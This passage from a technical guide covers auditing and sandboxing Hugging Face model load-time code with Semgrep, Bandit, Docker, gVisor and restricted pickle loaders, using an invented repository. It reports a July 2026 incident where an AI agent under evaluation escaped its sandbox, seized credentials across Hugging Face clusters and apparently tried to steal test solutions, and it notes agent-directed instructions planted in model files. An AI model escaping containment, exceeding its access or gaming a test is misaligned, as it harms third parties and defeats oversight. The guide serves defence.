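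A reviewer can check for faults B and E with two Semgrep rules. The third rule below matches downloads made through the `requests` library. According to Bandit's *blacklist_calls*, B310 matches calls to Python's own `urllib` but not to `requests`.

```yaml
# ---- model-rules.yml ----
rules:
  - id: fixed-trust-flag
    languages: [python]
    severity: ERROR
    message: This call lets another repository run code. Ask the user first.
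    patterns:
      - pattern: $LOADER.from_pretrained(..., trust_remote_code=$VALUE, ...)
      - metavariable-regex:
          metavariable: $VALUE
          regex: ^(True|[1-9]\d*)$
  - id: install-during-load
    languages: [python]
    severity: ERROR
    message: Loading a model should not install software.
    pattern: 'subprocess.$RUN([..., "pip", "install", ...], ...)'
  - id: request-during-load
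    languages: [python]
    severity: ERROR
    message: Check what this call fetches and who can change it.
    pattern: requests.$METHOD(...)
```

Names that begin with a dollar sign stand for any piece of code, and three dots stand for any number of arguments or list items. The first rule would also match calls like the ones vLLM's developers had to repair. It does not match the repaired version of fault E, which passes a variable.

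The rules match only the code patterns they describe. If the code passes the install command as a string instead of a list, the second rule misses it, but Bandit's general rules for starting programs would still report the line. This is a good reason to run both tools.

### Four rules and most of the noise

In the study by Siddiq and colleagues, one rule dominated each tool's results on Hugging Face. The last column is calculated from the percentages in the paper.

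| Tool | Most frequent rule | Matches | Share of the tool's findings | Findings without that rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit | Use of `assert` | 74,298 | 78% | About 20,750 |
| Semgrep | NumPy inside PyTorch code | 1,946 | 42% | About 2,650 |
| CodeQL | Timing attack against a secret | 34,132 | 98% | About 530 |
| YARA | JT 3D file format | 24,778 | 83% | About 5,240 |

These four rules account for roughly 82% of what the four tools reported on Hugging Face, and none of them matches any of faults A to F.

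The Semgrep rule is probably Trail of Bits' *numpy-in-pytorch-modules*, which Trail of Bits categorises as "performance". It flags code that mixes NumPy and PyTorch because this can slow a model down and cause trouble when exporting it to ONNX, a format for moving models between programs. Siddiq and colleagues appear to have counted a repository as affected if Semgrep reported anything in it. Some of the 1,691 repositories that Semgrep flagged on Hugging Face may therefore have no security findings.

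#### The CodeQL timing alerts

In a timing attack, an attacker works out a secret by measuring how long a program takes to reject wrong guesses. An ordinary string comparison can stop at the first character that differs, so a guess with the right beginning takes slightly longer to reject. Sqreen's *Timing Attacks against String Comparison* demonstrates this on a small web application that compares a token in each request with a stored one. The attack requires a program that keeps answering guesses, and code that loads a model on the user's own machine does not normally answer requests from strangers. Anyone who can already run programs on that machine has easier ways to read a secret.

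The alerts may not concern secrets. Language-model code constantly compares one token with another, for example to find the end of a text, and a query that recognises secrets by variable names would report those comparisons. This is an inference, because the paper shows none of the flagged lines. Siddiq and colleagues read the alerts as a sign of insecure comparisons in security-sensitive code, but the numbers alone are not enough evidence for that.

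A reviewer with hundreds of similar alerts can check a random sample before ignoring the rest. Suppose none of 30 randomly chosen alerts turns out to be real. If 10% of all the alerts were real, the chance of such a result would be:

0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.042

The share of real alerts is then very probably below 10%. The reviewer can turn the rule off for this repository and record why. If the rule could detect something very damaging, a larger sample is worth checking, since 10% of several hundred alerts would still be dozens of real problems.

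#### The YARA matches

JT is a format for 3D engineering models, and there is little reason to store such files in a language model repository. File format signatures are often only a few bytes long, so they can match unrelated files by chance. That probably explains most of the 24,778 matches, though the paper does not examine any of them individually.

The results for OpenMMLab support this reading. Two of its three most common YARA matches are for audio formats, although the hub specialises in computer vision. One of these formats is TTA, which is also the abbreviation for test-time augmentation, a common way of improving predictions in computer vision. The rule may have matched that abbreviation in ordinary code.

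The paper's conclusion states that most of the malicious code it found consists of signs of "environmental evasion", meaning checks for virtual machines such as QEMU, VMware and VirtualBox. Malware sometimes makes such checks to avoid analysis. But the results section describes the matches as signs of particular files or checks, not as confirmed malware, and the study identifies no harmful program among them. On Hugging Face, the rules for QEMU and VirtualBox each had 1,260 matches, together about 8% of the total. The equal numbers suggest that both rules matched the same files, perhaps because each file names several virtual machines. A diagnostic tool or a long word list could include those names for harmless reasons.

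YARA is still useful for checking files for signatures of known attacks. A reviewer who gets a match should open the file and find the matching text before concluding anything from the rule's name.

### Why four scanners found nothing

Siddiq and colleagues also ran ClamAV, an open-source antivirus program, and the three model-file scanners on the repositories. None of the four reported anything in the Python code that can run when a model is loaded. Siddiq and colleagues attribute this to the tools' focus on saved model files. The tools could therefore have reported nothing even if every modelling file had contained fault D.

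The explanation fits ClamAV less well, because an antivirus program can check files of any type. Its result is some evidence that the reachable Python files contained no malware in its database. The paper does not report what the scanners found in the model files. Such files can be harmful. Siddiq and colleagues cite earlier work in which the MalHug tool identified 91 malicious models and nine malicious dataset scripts.

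For fault F, a model-file scanner checks the vocabulary file, not the code that opens it, so it cannot find the fault in the loader. The original `vocab.pkl` contains an ordinary dictionary and should pass. The scanner is still worth running on every new copy because it may well catch harmful instructions that someone else has put in that file.

### What a clean badge on a hub means

As of October 2025, Hugging Face was the only one of the five hubs with documented automated scanning. It ran ClamAV, PickleScan and TruffleHog on every push, and added results from commercial scanners by Protect AI and JFrog. Its pages marked files as clean or infected and showed notices about custom code, but the loading examples that users copy from a model's page had no warning beside the trust flag. Nobody appears to have published a newer comparison, and any of the hubs may have added checks since.

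| Clean result from | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| ClamAV | The file matches no malware signature that the program has | New malware, and honest code with faults B to F |
| PickleScan | The scanner recognised no dangerous call in the pickle | Code elsewhere that opens other pickles without restrictions |
| TruffleHog | The scanner confirmed no working secret | Tokens for services it cannot test |

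Heron could easily have a clean badge on every file. Its Python code contains no malware, its vocabulary is harmless, and TruffleHog probably could not test the token in fault A. The badge covers only the files in Heron's repository, not `heron-encoder` or the package that fault B installs.

The hub scans files after the author uploads them, so a user can download a new file before any result is available. Even a finished scan can miss a completely fake model, as happened with one of the false Qwen2 models in 2026. A scanner warning is a good reason not to load a model, but users should still read the code when there is no warning.

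### Checking configuration files

Bandit and the rules above scan only Python, so they don't cover `config.json`. The kernel flaw in GitLab's *CVE-2026-4372* (2026) and the LightGlue flaw in OSV's *PYSEC 2026 2290* both depended on a value in that file, which a reviewer who scanned only the Python files would have missed.

Commercial scanners have begun to check Hydra targets. Palo Alto Networks publishes the conditions under which its product flags them, but not its error rates, so customers cannot tell how many harmful files it misses or how many harmless ones it flags.

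A reviewer can search for the known fields with a short script, which only reads text:

```python
# ---- check_config.py ----
import json, sys

WATCHED = {"auto_map", "_target_", "trust_remote_code",
           "_attn_implementation_internal"}

def search(value, path):
    if isinstance(value, dict):
        for key, item in value.items():
            if key in WATCHED:
                print(f"{path}{key} = {item}")
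            search(item, f"{path}{key}.")
    elif isinstance(value, list):
        for number, item in enumerate(value):
            search(item, f"{path}{number}.")

for name in sys.argv[1:]:
    with open(name, encoding="utf-8") as file:
        search(json.load(file), f"{name}: ")
```

For Heron, the script prints the two `auto_map` entries, which name local files. It does not print `attention_scale`, because that name looks harmless and only the call to `eval` in the Python code makes the setting dangerous, so the reviewer needs to check the Python code as well as run the script. To read a YAML file from a NeMo archive, the script would need a safe YAML reader in place of `json.load`.

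### Using a language model as a reviewer

Current language models can follow a setting from one file to another and explain what the code does with it, which simple pattern rules cannot do. No published study appears to have measured how often these models miss a fault in load-time code or report a harmless line.

The nearest measured result concerns credentials. Biringa and Kul used two older language models, BERT and GPT-2, to turn strings into lists of numbers, then trained a small network to sort those lists into eight types of credential. Their F1 score, which combines precision P and recall R as 2PR ÷ (P + R), was 13% better than the best earlier result on a public benchmark. As they describe the network, it has an output for each type of credential but none for harmless text. We can therefore infer little from the improvement about how the method would treat `pad_token`, and nothing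 about how a modern model would review a whole repository.

A team can test its own model reviewer by planting known faults. It might put faults A to F into copies of ten clean repositories, one fault per copy, and ask the model to review all 60 copies and the ten originals. If the model finds 54 of the 60 faults, its recall on this test is 90%. Its reports on the originals show how many false alarms to expect. The test will be easier than real work if the planted faults all look alike.

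The reviewing model should have no access to credentials and no permission to run the code. Some of the malicious GGUF files described earlier contained instructions for coding agents, and a comment in a Python file could contain them too. A reviewer can use the model's report to decide where to look, but should confirm each finding in the file and not dismiss another tool's finding because of the model's report.

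### Checks before publication

Authors can run most of these tools automatically before each upload. Trail of Bits' *semgrep-rules* recommends its own rules for this use because pattern checks are fast and need little preparation. Only a few rules should be able to block publication, because authors will soon turn off the whole check if harmless `assert` statements stop every upload.

1. Search every file and the Git history for secrets, and block the upload if any credential still works.
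2. List the files that loading can reach, including files named in `auto_map`, and save their names in `reachable.txt`.
3. Run the blocking rules on those files. They cover process starts, network calls, `eval` and `exec`, unrestricted pickles, downloads without a commit hash, and fixed trust flags.
4. Check the configuration files and read every entry that names code or another repository.
5. Run all the remaining rules on the whole repository, and save the results as advice that does not stop the upload.

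The commands for the first and third steps could look like this:

```bash
trufflehog git file://. --results=verified --fail

xargs bandit -t B102,B301,B307,B310,B501,B602,B603,B604,B605,B606,B614,B615 \
    < reachable.txt

xargs semgrep scan --error --config model-rules.yml < reachable.txt
```

Each command returns an error code if it finds something, so the publishing script can stop. B501 detects web requests with certificate checks turned off, the possible seventh fault mentioned earlier. The TruffleHog command would probably miss fault A, so the author should also read the low-severity password findings from the last step for the few files involved. This takes a minute or two for a tokeniser with seven special tokens.

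Before the repairs, the Bandit command would stop Heron because of faults B, C, D and F, and Semgrep would stop it because of B and E. After all the repairs, neither tool should report anything in the four listed files. The author's conversion script, `convert_vocab.py`, still opens a pickle and would trigger Bandit's B301 check if it were listed. Users don't need that script to load the model, so the simplest solution is to leave it out of the upload.

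Authors sometimes have a good reason to keep a blocked line, such as a call to a program that reports which graphics card is present. Bandit skips a line that ends with the comment `# nosec`, and adding the rule's number limits the exception to that rule. The author should write the reason next to the comment. Anyone reviewing a stranger's repository should run Bandit with `--ignore-nosec`, so that the report includes findings on lines the stranger exempted.

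### What static checks miss

Static checks cover only the files the reviewer gives them, so `heron-encoder` needs the same checks at its pinned commit. Code downloaded from an ordinary website is harder to check because the site may have no fixed version to inspect. This is one reason to block network calls in load-time code even if the current download is harmless.

Static checks have a similar gap with dynamic imports, whose names are not fixed text. Semgrep found two on OpenMMLab, but its rule shows only where the program chooses a file, not which one. The simplest fix is to import one named file instead.

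An author who wants to hide harmful code can also write it to match none of the rules. Passing the checks is therefore much better evidence about one's own repository than about a stranger's.

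## Loading the model in a sandbox

Even code that a scanner misses has to open a file, make a network connection or start a program to do most kinds of harm. A sandbox limits those actions, so it can stop code that a reviewer has misread or never found. Testing the invented repository in a sandbox takes two short scripts, a container and a few runs.

### What load-time code can reach

Because a loading script runs with the user's own access, it can reach far more than the project folder on a developer's laptop or a rented server:

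| Place | What is often there |
|---|---|
| Home directory | SSH keys, cloud keys, the hub token, browser sessions |
| Environment variables | Keys for logging services and paid APIs |
| Cloud metadata service | Temporary credentials for the company's cloud account |
| Internal network | Databases and notebooks that accept any connection from inside |
| Docker's control socket | In effect, administrator rights over the machine |

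A cloud server can request temporary credentials from its provider's metadata service at a fixed address, and any program on the server can normally send that request. Deleting every key from the disk therefore does not remove this access.

### Downloading and loading in separate processes

One process should have network access but run no model code, and another should run the model code without a network. The first is short:

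```python
# ---- fetch.py: uses the network, runs no model code ----
from huggingface_hub import snapshot_download

for name, commit in [
    ("heron", "<full commit hash>"),
    ("heron-encoder", "<full commit hash>"),
]:
    snapshot_download(f"example-lab/{name}", revision=commit,
                      local_dir=f"review/{name}")
```

`snapshot_download` only copies files, and because the commits are pinned, a later test will use the same files. Downloading a public model doesn't require a token. For a gated model, the reviewer can use a read-only token that is kept out of the second process.

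The packages come next, on the same operating system that the container will use:

```bash
pip download --require-hashes --only-binary=:all: \
    -r requirements.txt -d wheels
```

The `--only-binary` option makes pip accept only ready-built files, so it doesn't run a stranger's build script during the download. The reviewer then builds a container image, here called `heron-review`, from Python, these packages and the test script shown below. Docker, the best-known program for running containers, can start it like this:

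```bash
docker run --rm \
    --network none \
    --user 65534:65534 --cap-drop ALL \
    --security-opt no-new-privileges \
    --read-only --tmpfs /tmp:rw,noexec,nosuid,size=2g \
    --memory 16g --cpus 4 --pids-limit 512 \
    --env HOME=/tmp \
    --mount type=bind,src="$PWD/review",dst=/models,readonly \
    heron-review python /app/load_test.py
```

| Options | Effect |
|---|---|
| `--network none` | The code cannot contact any other machine |
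| `--user`, `--cap-drop`, `no-new-privileges` | The code has no administrator rights and cannot gain them by starting a privileged program |
| `--read-only`, `readonly` | The code can write only to `/tmp`, which disappears when the container stops |
| `--memory`, `--cpus`, `--pids-limit` | A runaway load cannot freeze the whole machine |

The memory limit depends on the model's size. A model with three billion parameters takes up 6 GB at two bytes per parameter, or 12 GB if the library converts them to four-byte numbers, so a 16 GB limit is reasonable.

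Docker doesn't share the user's home directory or environment variables with a container unless the command includes them. People often include both to reuse a download cache or a token, which gives the model's code access to most of what the sandbox was meant to protect.

A sandbox's network block has to cover more than web traffic. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* recommends considering DNS, telemetry and metadata channels in any AI sandbox. DNS, which translates domain names into internet addresses, can carry stolen data in the names a program looks up. `--network none` closes all of these routes, whereas a firewall that blocks only web traffic may leave some open.

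### Recording what the code does

A blocked action is more useful if the reviewer can see it. Since version 3.8, Python has reported actions such as opening a file to functions called audit hooks. The test script installs one and then loads the tokeniser and the model:

```python
# ---- load_test.py ----
import sys
from transformers import AutoModel, AutoTokenizer

WATCHED = {"compile", "open", "os.system", "pickle.find_class",
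           "socket.connect", "socket.getaddrinfo", "subprocess.Popen"}

def record(event, args):
    if event in WATCHED:
        print(event, repr(args)[:200], file=sys.stderr)

sys.addaudithook(record)

for loader in (AutoTokenizer, AutoModel):
    try:
        loader.from_pretrained("/models/heron", trust_remote_code=True)
    except Exception as error:
        print("Loading stopped:", error, file=sys.stderr)
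```

The hook covers only what this one process does through Python. If the model's code starts pip, the hook records the command but not what pip does next, because pip runs as a new process without the hook. Compiled code can also bypass the hook. For example, Hugging Face's download component `hf_xet` is written in Rust and makes its own network connections.

A system-call trace fills these gaps. Programs make system calls to ask the operating system's kernel (its core, unrelated to the graphics-card kernels described earlier) to open files, connect to other machines or start programs. The Linux tool `strace` prints these calls. If the image includes it, the reviewer can replace the last line of the Docker command:

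```bash
    heron-review strace -f -e trace=%file,%network,%process \
    python /app/load_test.py 2> trace.txt
```

The `-f` option includes child processes such as pip. The record goes to a file outside the container, where the model's code cannot edit it.

A sandbox that doesn't record file access can miss many malicious models. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested ModelTracer, a tool that opens a pickle file and raises an alarm if it detects any of four system calls, which start programs, create or connect network sockets, and change file permissions. ModelTracer missed 40 of 84 malicious files, partly because it did not treat reading or writing files as suspicious.

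A full trace runs to thousands of lines, most of them from Python looking for its own modules. The reviewer can first record a trace of an ordinary model with no custom code, then compare the two. The reviewer then looks for files outside `/models`, `/tmp` and the Python folders, and for any program or network address that doesn't appear in the ordinary model's trace. The reviewer can also put a made-up cloud key in the container's home directory. If the trace shows that the model's code opened the key, that needs an explanation.

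### What the test shows for faults A to F

The table assumes the original code, with none of the repairs.

| Fault | What the sandbox blocks | What the record shows |
|---|---|---|
| A: token in the file | Use of the token during the test | Nothing, because no code uses the token |
| B: package installed during import | The download | The pip command |
| C: second model not pinned | The download | A lookup of Hugging Face's address |
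| D: `eval` on a setting | Access to anything outside the container | A `compile` event with the text `64 ** -0.5` |
| E: trust flag fixed to `True` | Access to anything outside the container | The encoder's Python files opening without a new question |
| F: unrestricted pickle | Access to anything outside the container | `vocab.pkl` opening, and any function or class it requests |

The reviewer needs three runs to see all of this. Without a network, the installation in fault B and the import after it both fail, and the model stops loading before its code reaches C, D or E. The reviewer has to add a checked copy of `heron-kernels` to the image and start again. The second run shows D and then stops at C. Before the third run, the reviewer changes the encoder's name in the copied code to `/models/heron-encoder`, and E becomes visible.

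The `HF_HUB_OFFLINE` setting, recommended earlier for local copies, should stay off during the second run. When it is on, Hugging Face's library stops before trying to connect, so the record would not show the attempted lookup.

For fault F, a reviewer can use the record to tell a harmless file from a suspicious one. A dictionary of words and numbers needs no outside functions, so the original vocabulary produces no `pickle.find_class` event. If a copy of the model produces one while the tokeniser loads, the reviewer should find out what caused it. The `compile` events are harder to interpret, because Python's standard library also builds some classes from text.

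### Python limits, containers and virtual machines

| Method | What separates the code from the machine | Main cost | Suitable for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits inside Python | Nothing outside the Python process | Very little | Recording, and catching accidents |
| Container | The host's own kernel | Some set-up | Code from a known, honest author |
| gVisor | A second kernel that runs as an ordinary program | Slower file and network operations | Strangers' code |
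| Small virtual machine | A complete kernel of its own and the processor's virtualisation features | More memory and a separate disk image | Strangers' code near valuable data |

Restrictions enforced inside Python are weak because the model's code runs in the same process. A developer might replace `open` with a version that checks each file name, but the model's code can often find the original function through another object. A compiled extension can bypass the replacement by calling the operating system directly. Python's documentation states that audit hooks are unsuitable for building a sandbox because malicious code can easily get around them.

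A container gives a program its own view of files, processes and networks, but every container uses the host's kernel, and some flaws in that kernel let code escape. gVisor, an open-source project from Google, handles most system calls in its own kernel, which has few rights on the host. Once gVisor is installed, adding `--runtime=runsc` to the Docker command runs the container with it. gVisor slows down programs that open many small files, as Python does during imports, but has little effect on long calculations.

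Virtual machines isolate code more strongly than containers do. To escape from a small one, such as those created by Amazon's Firecracker, an attacker usually has to find a flaw in the program that runs the machine or in the processor. Docker Desktop on Windows and macOS runs its containers inside a virtual machine, so code that escapes from a container there is still inside the virtual machine, though it may reach any folders the user has shared with that machine.

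Isolation also takes effort to maintain. Siddiq and colleagues read many complaints from developers whose custom models would not run on managed hosting services, partly because those services restrict remote code. A reviewer will probably run into similar failures, and should fix each one by supplying the missing file rather than loosening the restriction that exposed it.

### What a graphics card adds

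A container with access to a graphics card can send requests to the card's driver, part of which runs in the host's kernel. A flaw in the driver can therefore let code escape the container.

The software that gives containers access to graphics cards can also have flaws. In July 2025, Wiz reported one in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, CVE-2025-23266. While preparing a container, the toolkit ran a helper program on the host with administrator rights. The helper accepted environment variables from the container image, so a malicious image could use them to make the helper load the attacker's code. NVIDIA rated the flaw 9.0 out of 10 for severity and fixed it in version 1.17.8.

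The attack took effect while the container was starting, before any program inside it ran. Load-time code inside `heron-review` could not have used it directly, because the reviewer had already built the image. Someone who ran a stranger's ready-made image, trusting the container to make it safe, would have been exposed. For a test load, it is safer to build the image oneself and only inspect a model author's image, not run it.

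Stronger isolation is harder to combine with a graphics card. gVisor passes a limited set of driver requests to the host, so sandboxed code can still reach some driver flaws, and a virtual machine often needs a whole card. NVIDIA's *How to Run Isolated Tenant Kubernetes Clusters on Shared GPU Infrastructure* recommends sharing one card among trusted internal teams, and using separate servers, networks and storage for untrusted users.

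The simplest approach is to run the test without a GPU. Most models can load on a CPU, though slowly, and the reviewer only needs to see what the code does. If the code runs differently when it detects a GPU, the reviewer has to read the GPU-specific code or repeat the test on a separate machine with one.

### Restricted loaders

A restricted loader limits only which functions a saved file can call while Python rebuilds the file's objects. The loader runs inside Python, but it is stronger than the Python limits above because it executes a pickle file's instructions one at a time and can refuse any of them.

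PyTorch's `weights_only` mode works this way, with a short allow-list, and has had two serious flaws. In PyTorch 2.5.1 and earlier, a crafted file could run code despite the setting (CVE-2025-32434). According to OSV, the later memory flaw, mentioned with Bandit's rule B614, arose because the loader did not check that it was applying dictionary instructions only to dictionaries, or that a file's declared size matched its data. PyTorch fixed this in version 2.10.0. GitHub's advisory of January 27, 2026 lists the flaw's severity as 8.8.

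The allow-list also blocks many harmless models. Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 popular Hugging Face repositories with only pickle weights and found that 219 (15.4%) contained a file the mode would block. Some libraries, including the text-analysis library Flair, turn the protection off for this reason.

#### How PickleBall builds its lists

PickleBall tries to solve this by making a separate allow-list for each library. It analyses the library's source code before loading anything:

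1. It starts with the class of object that the library expects to find in the file.
2. If the class has a `__reduce__` method, PickleBall allows the function that this method names for rebuilding the object, and adds the types of the function's arguments to a queue.
3. If the class has no such method, PickleBall allows the class itself and adds its subclasses and the types of its attributes to the queue.
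4. It repeats this for each new class until the queue is empty.

The result is a list of names a file may import and a much shorter list of functions it may call. For Flair, the lists have 1,186 and 62 entries. If a file refers to something on neither list, PickleBall inserts a placeholder and stops the program only if something tries to use the placeholder. Several Flair models contain leftover training settings that PickleBall's analysis missed, but they still load correctly because nothing uses those settings.

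Kellas and colleagues compared four tools on 84 malicious files and 252 apparently harmless models from 16 libraries:

| Tool | Malicious files caught | Harmless models accepted |
|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 75 of 84 | 236 of 252 |
| ModelTracer | 44 of 84 | 252 of 252 |
| `weights_only` | 84 of 84 | 157 of 252 |
| PickleBall | 84 of 84 | 201 of 252 |

PickleBall rejected 51 harmless models. Of these, 44 came from two families of YOLO models and were rejected mainly because their files refer to the same code by inconsistent names. Its perfect score on malicious files should be read with caution, because scanners had already found 82 of the 84 on Hugging Face, and these files call functions that no model needs. An attacker who knew PickleBall's lists would instead try to combine permitted functions into something harmful. Kellas and colleagues know of no such attack but do not rule one out.

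The median extra loading time was only 0.42 milliseconds, but both sides of the comparison used Python's slower version of pickle. Someone switching from the usual fast version might notice a bigger delay. Five of the 16 libraries needed manual changes to their source code before PickleBall could analyse them.

A restricted loader helps with only one of Heron's faults, F. PickleBall explicitly assumes that the library that loads the model is trustworthy, and neither it nor `weights_only` restricts what a repository's Python files can do. If the file holds only a plain vocabulary, converting it to JSON, as shown earlier, is simpler.

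### The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

Hugging Face has to process files from strangers, and in July 2026 its isolation failed. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that a malicious dataset exploited two weaknesses in the company's automatic dataset processing and ran code on a worker, one of the programs that process datasets. The intruder then took control of the node, the server running the worker, collected cloud and cluster credentials, and moved into several other internal clusters over a weekend.

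The intruder was an AI agent, though Hugging Face did not know whose when it published the statement on July 16. OpenAI has since confirmed that its own models carried out the intrusion during an internal cybersecurity evaluation. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the detailed timeline that Hugging Face published on July 27. The company believes the agent was trying to cheat on its test by stealing the solutions.

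The timeline also revises the first statement, which described both weaknesses as ways to run code. As the security company Elastic points out, one of them only returned the contents of local files. Those contents included secrets from the worker's environment, so an attacker could steal the worker's credentials through that flaw alone.

The worker was already in a container, and a container on its own was clearly not enough. The missing layer was a barrier between that container and the credentials and services around it. Akamai's *Not the Coyote, but the Road Runner* lists the steps of the attack, four of which correspond to limits in this section:

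| What the intruder did | What would have made it harder |
|---|---|
| Read credentials from the worker's environment | An environment with no secrets in it |
| Obtained the node's credentials from the metadata service | No route from the worker to that service |
| Started a privileged container with access to the node's disk | A cluster that refuses such containers |
| Used one credential that was valid almost everywhere | A separate, narrow credential for each task |

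The attack went from running code in one container to holding administrator rights on several clusters in less than 13 hours, according to the software developer Simon Willison. Akamai considers every step routine and thinks none would have looked unusual in a 2015 security test. AI may have contributed to the speed, but the same limits would have slowed a human attacker.

Hugging Face could not have used `--network none`, because a worker has to fetch datasets and return results. The usual alternative is a short list of permitted destinations, but such a list might well have allowed the routes the agent used to send back its output, which were Hugging Face's own API and datasets the agent controlled. The agent had earlier escaped from OpenAI's sandbox through a flaw in a package proxy, one of the main network routes OpenAI had left open.

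The same problem could arise with Heron if a reviewer let the container reach a package mirror so that the installation in fault B can finish. The mirror would then be part of the sandbox's boundary, and a flaw in it could let code escape. The reviewer can avoid this by putting the checked package into the container image.

Hugging Face fixed the weaknesses, rebuilt the affected servers, replaced credentials and tightened the rules on what can run in its clusters. It found no tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces. These repairs protect the company's servers but do not isolate a model on a user's own computer. Siddiq and colleagues found no hub with full sandboxing in October 2025, and they want hubs to isolate untrusted code by default. But a hub does not control the machine where a user loads a model, so the loading library or the user would have to provide the isolation there.

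### What a test load cannot show

A clean record covers one load on one machine. Code can wait for a certain date, look for a company's network name, or act only when it finds a graphics card. It can also behave differently if it recognises a test. Repeating the load helps less than one might expect. If the code acts at random on one load in a hundred, the chance that 20 test loads all miss it is:

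0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82

The test script also never gives the model an input, so the body of `forward` does not run. Adding a few sample inputs would run it, but some code runs only during training. The attack by Li and colleagues, for example, activates only during fine-tuning, so a test load would show nothing unusual.

The model therefore also needs limits in production, where it handles real data. The process that holds the model can run without network access while a second process receives requests and passes them to it. The model's process should have no credentials of its own, and the operator should keep recording new files, programs and connection attempts.

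Network limits cannot stop a model's answers from leaking data, because the answers have to leave the sandbox. A team that wants to fine-tune on confidential data can reduce this risk by choosing an architecture that Transformers already includes and leaving `trust_remote_code` off.

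## Publishing a model with less load-time code

The repairs so far have kept most of the original structure of Heron, the invented repository. An author preparing a new release can go further and remove most of the load-time code, which leaves users much less code to read, test and isolate.

### Four ways to publish a new design

| Option | Delay before release | Work afterwards | Who can load the model |
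|---|---|---|---|
| Use an architecture the library already has | None | Very little | Anyone, with the trust flag off |
| Add the new architecture to the library | Until the maintainers accept and release it | Shared with the maintainers | Anyone who has upgraded |
| Publish a separate package | Short | New releases, security fixes, guarding the PyPI account | People who are allowed to install packages |
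| Ship custom code that only defines classes | None | Repairs when the library changes | People who are willing to turn on the trust flag |

The first option suits more models than authors may think. A fine-tuned model normally has the same layers as its parent, so it needs only weights and settings. Authors can also move some changes in the arithmetic into the weights. Attention compares a query vector q with a key vector k and multiplies the result by a scale. If a model needs the scale s and the library uses s₀, the author can multiply the weights and biases that produce the queries by s ÷ s₀:

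s₀ × ((s ÷ s₀) q · k) = s × (q · k)

For attention heads 128 numbers wide, the usual scale is 1 ÷ √128, or about 0.088, so a model trained with 0.125 would need a factor of about 1.41. The method fails if the model normalises its queries afterwards, because that removes the factor. Heron's heads are 64 wide, so its scale of 0.125 is the usual one, and this part of the model never needed custom code.

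Adding a model's architecture to the Transformers library usually takes longest, and the maintainers may decline one that few people use. Developers in the discussions Siddiq and colleagues read asked for this because it removes the need for the `trust_remote_code` flag. Once the library supports the model, the author should delete the Python files and the `auto_map` entries. Otherwise, people who turn the flag on will keep running the repository's old copy. Users with an older version of Transformers can still load the last commit that contains the code.

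A separate package can register its classes with Transformers when a user imports it:

```python
# ---- __init__.py in the package heron-model ----
from transformers import AutoConfig, AutoModel
from .configuration_heron import HeronConfig
from .modeling_heron import HeronModel

AutoConfig.register("heron", HeronConfig)
AutoModel.register(HeronConfig, HeronModel)
```

Transformers then recognises the model type `heron` and can load the weights with the flag off. The package's code has the same access to the machine as custom code would, but users install it separately and can check its hash. A hosting service that accepts only a model's name may be unable to load the model. The package's author also has to treat every configuration file as untrusted, which the developers of Uni2TS and FlexTok did not do at first.

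Custom code in the repository is the quickest to publish, and it is safest if it only defines classes. The top level of each file should contain only imports, constants and definitions, and each `__init__` method should only check settings and create layers. Anyone who publishes custom code should state which version of Transformers they tested it with, because Siddiq and colleagues found many complaints about models that broke when the library changed.

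### The repaired repository

If Heron's other layers are new and its author needs to publish this week, custom code is the realistic choice, but the new version needs only three Python files. The comments show where the faults were.

```python
# ---- configuration_heron.py ----
from transformers import PreTrainedConfig

class HeronConfig(PreTrainedConfig):
    model_type = "heron"

    def __init__(self, attention_scale="inverse_sqrt",
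                 head_width=64, **kwargs):
        if type(head_width) is not int or not 1 <= head_width <= 1024:
            raise ValueError("head_width must be between 1 and 1024.")
        self.attention_scale = attention_scale
        self.head_width = head_width
        super().__init__(**kwargs)

# ---- encoder_heron.py: copied from heron-encoder after a review ----
import torch

class HeronEncoder(torch.nn.Module):
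    def __init__(self, config):
        super().__init__()
        self.layer = torch.nn.Linear(config.head_width, config.head_width)

# ---- modeling_heron.py ----
from torch.nn.functional import scaled_dot_product_attention
from transformers import PreTrainedModel
from .configuration_heron import HeronConfig
from .encoder_heron import HeronEncoder

SCALES = {
    "inverse_sqrt": lambda config: config.head_width ** -0.5,
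    "none": lambda config: 1.0,
    "64 ** -0.5": lambda config: 0.125,    # text in older copies
}

class HeronModel(PreTrainedModel):
    config_class = HeronConfig

    def __init__(self, config):
        super().__init__(config)
        if config.attention_scale not in SCALES:
            raise ValueError("Unknown attention_scale.")
        self.scale = SCALES[config.attention_scale](config)   # was D
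        self.encoder = HeronEncoder(config)                   # was C and E
        self.post_init()               # Transformers' own final set-up

    def attend(self, query, key, value):                      # was B
        return scaled_dot_product_attention(
            query, key, value, scale=self.scale)
```

Removing the tokeniser's code file eliminates faults A and F. The author revokes the token, then saves the vocabulary and splitting rules in `tokenizer.json`, which a general class in Transformers can read. The author also deletes the `auto_map` entry from `tokenizer_config.json`.

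PyTorch's built-in attention function replaces the `heron-kernels` package, so the model may run more slowly. The author copies the encoder into the repository if its licence allows this. To combine the weights, the author loads the old model once in a sandbox and saves it. Transformers writes both sets of weights together because the old code attached the encoder to the model. The author then runs the old and new versions on the same inputs and checks that the outputs agree apart from small rounding differences. The model will no longer pick up later fixes to the original encoder automatically, so the author has to watch for them.

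This is what still runs when a user loads the new version:

| Code | What it does during loading |
|---|---|
| Transformers, PyTorch and the packages they import | Reads the settings, weights and tokeniser files |
| Top level of the three Python files | Imports two libraries, defines three classes and builds the table of scales |
| `HeronConfig.__init__` | Checks and stores the settings |
| `HeronModel.__init__` and `HeronEncoder.__init__` | Choose a scale and create the layers |

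None of the author's code opens a file, contacts another machine or starts a program. Users still have to turn on the trust flag and should still pin the commit. The author can recommend a commit hash in the README, but it has to be from an earlier commit, since a file cannot contain the hash of its own commit.

### The end of dataset loading scripts

Hugging Face removed support for load-time code from its `datasets` library in version 4.0.0, released in 2025. Previously, a dataset could include a loading script, a Python file that fetched the data and arranged it in rows, and the library ran that script on the user's machine. The same version also removed the library's `trust_remote_code` setting.

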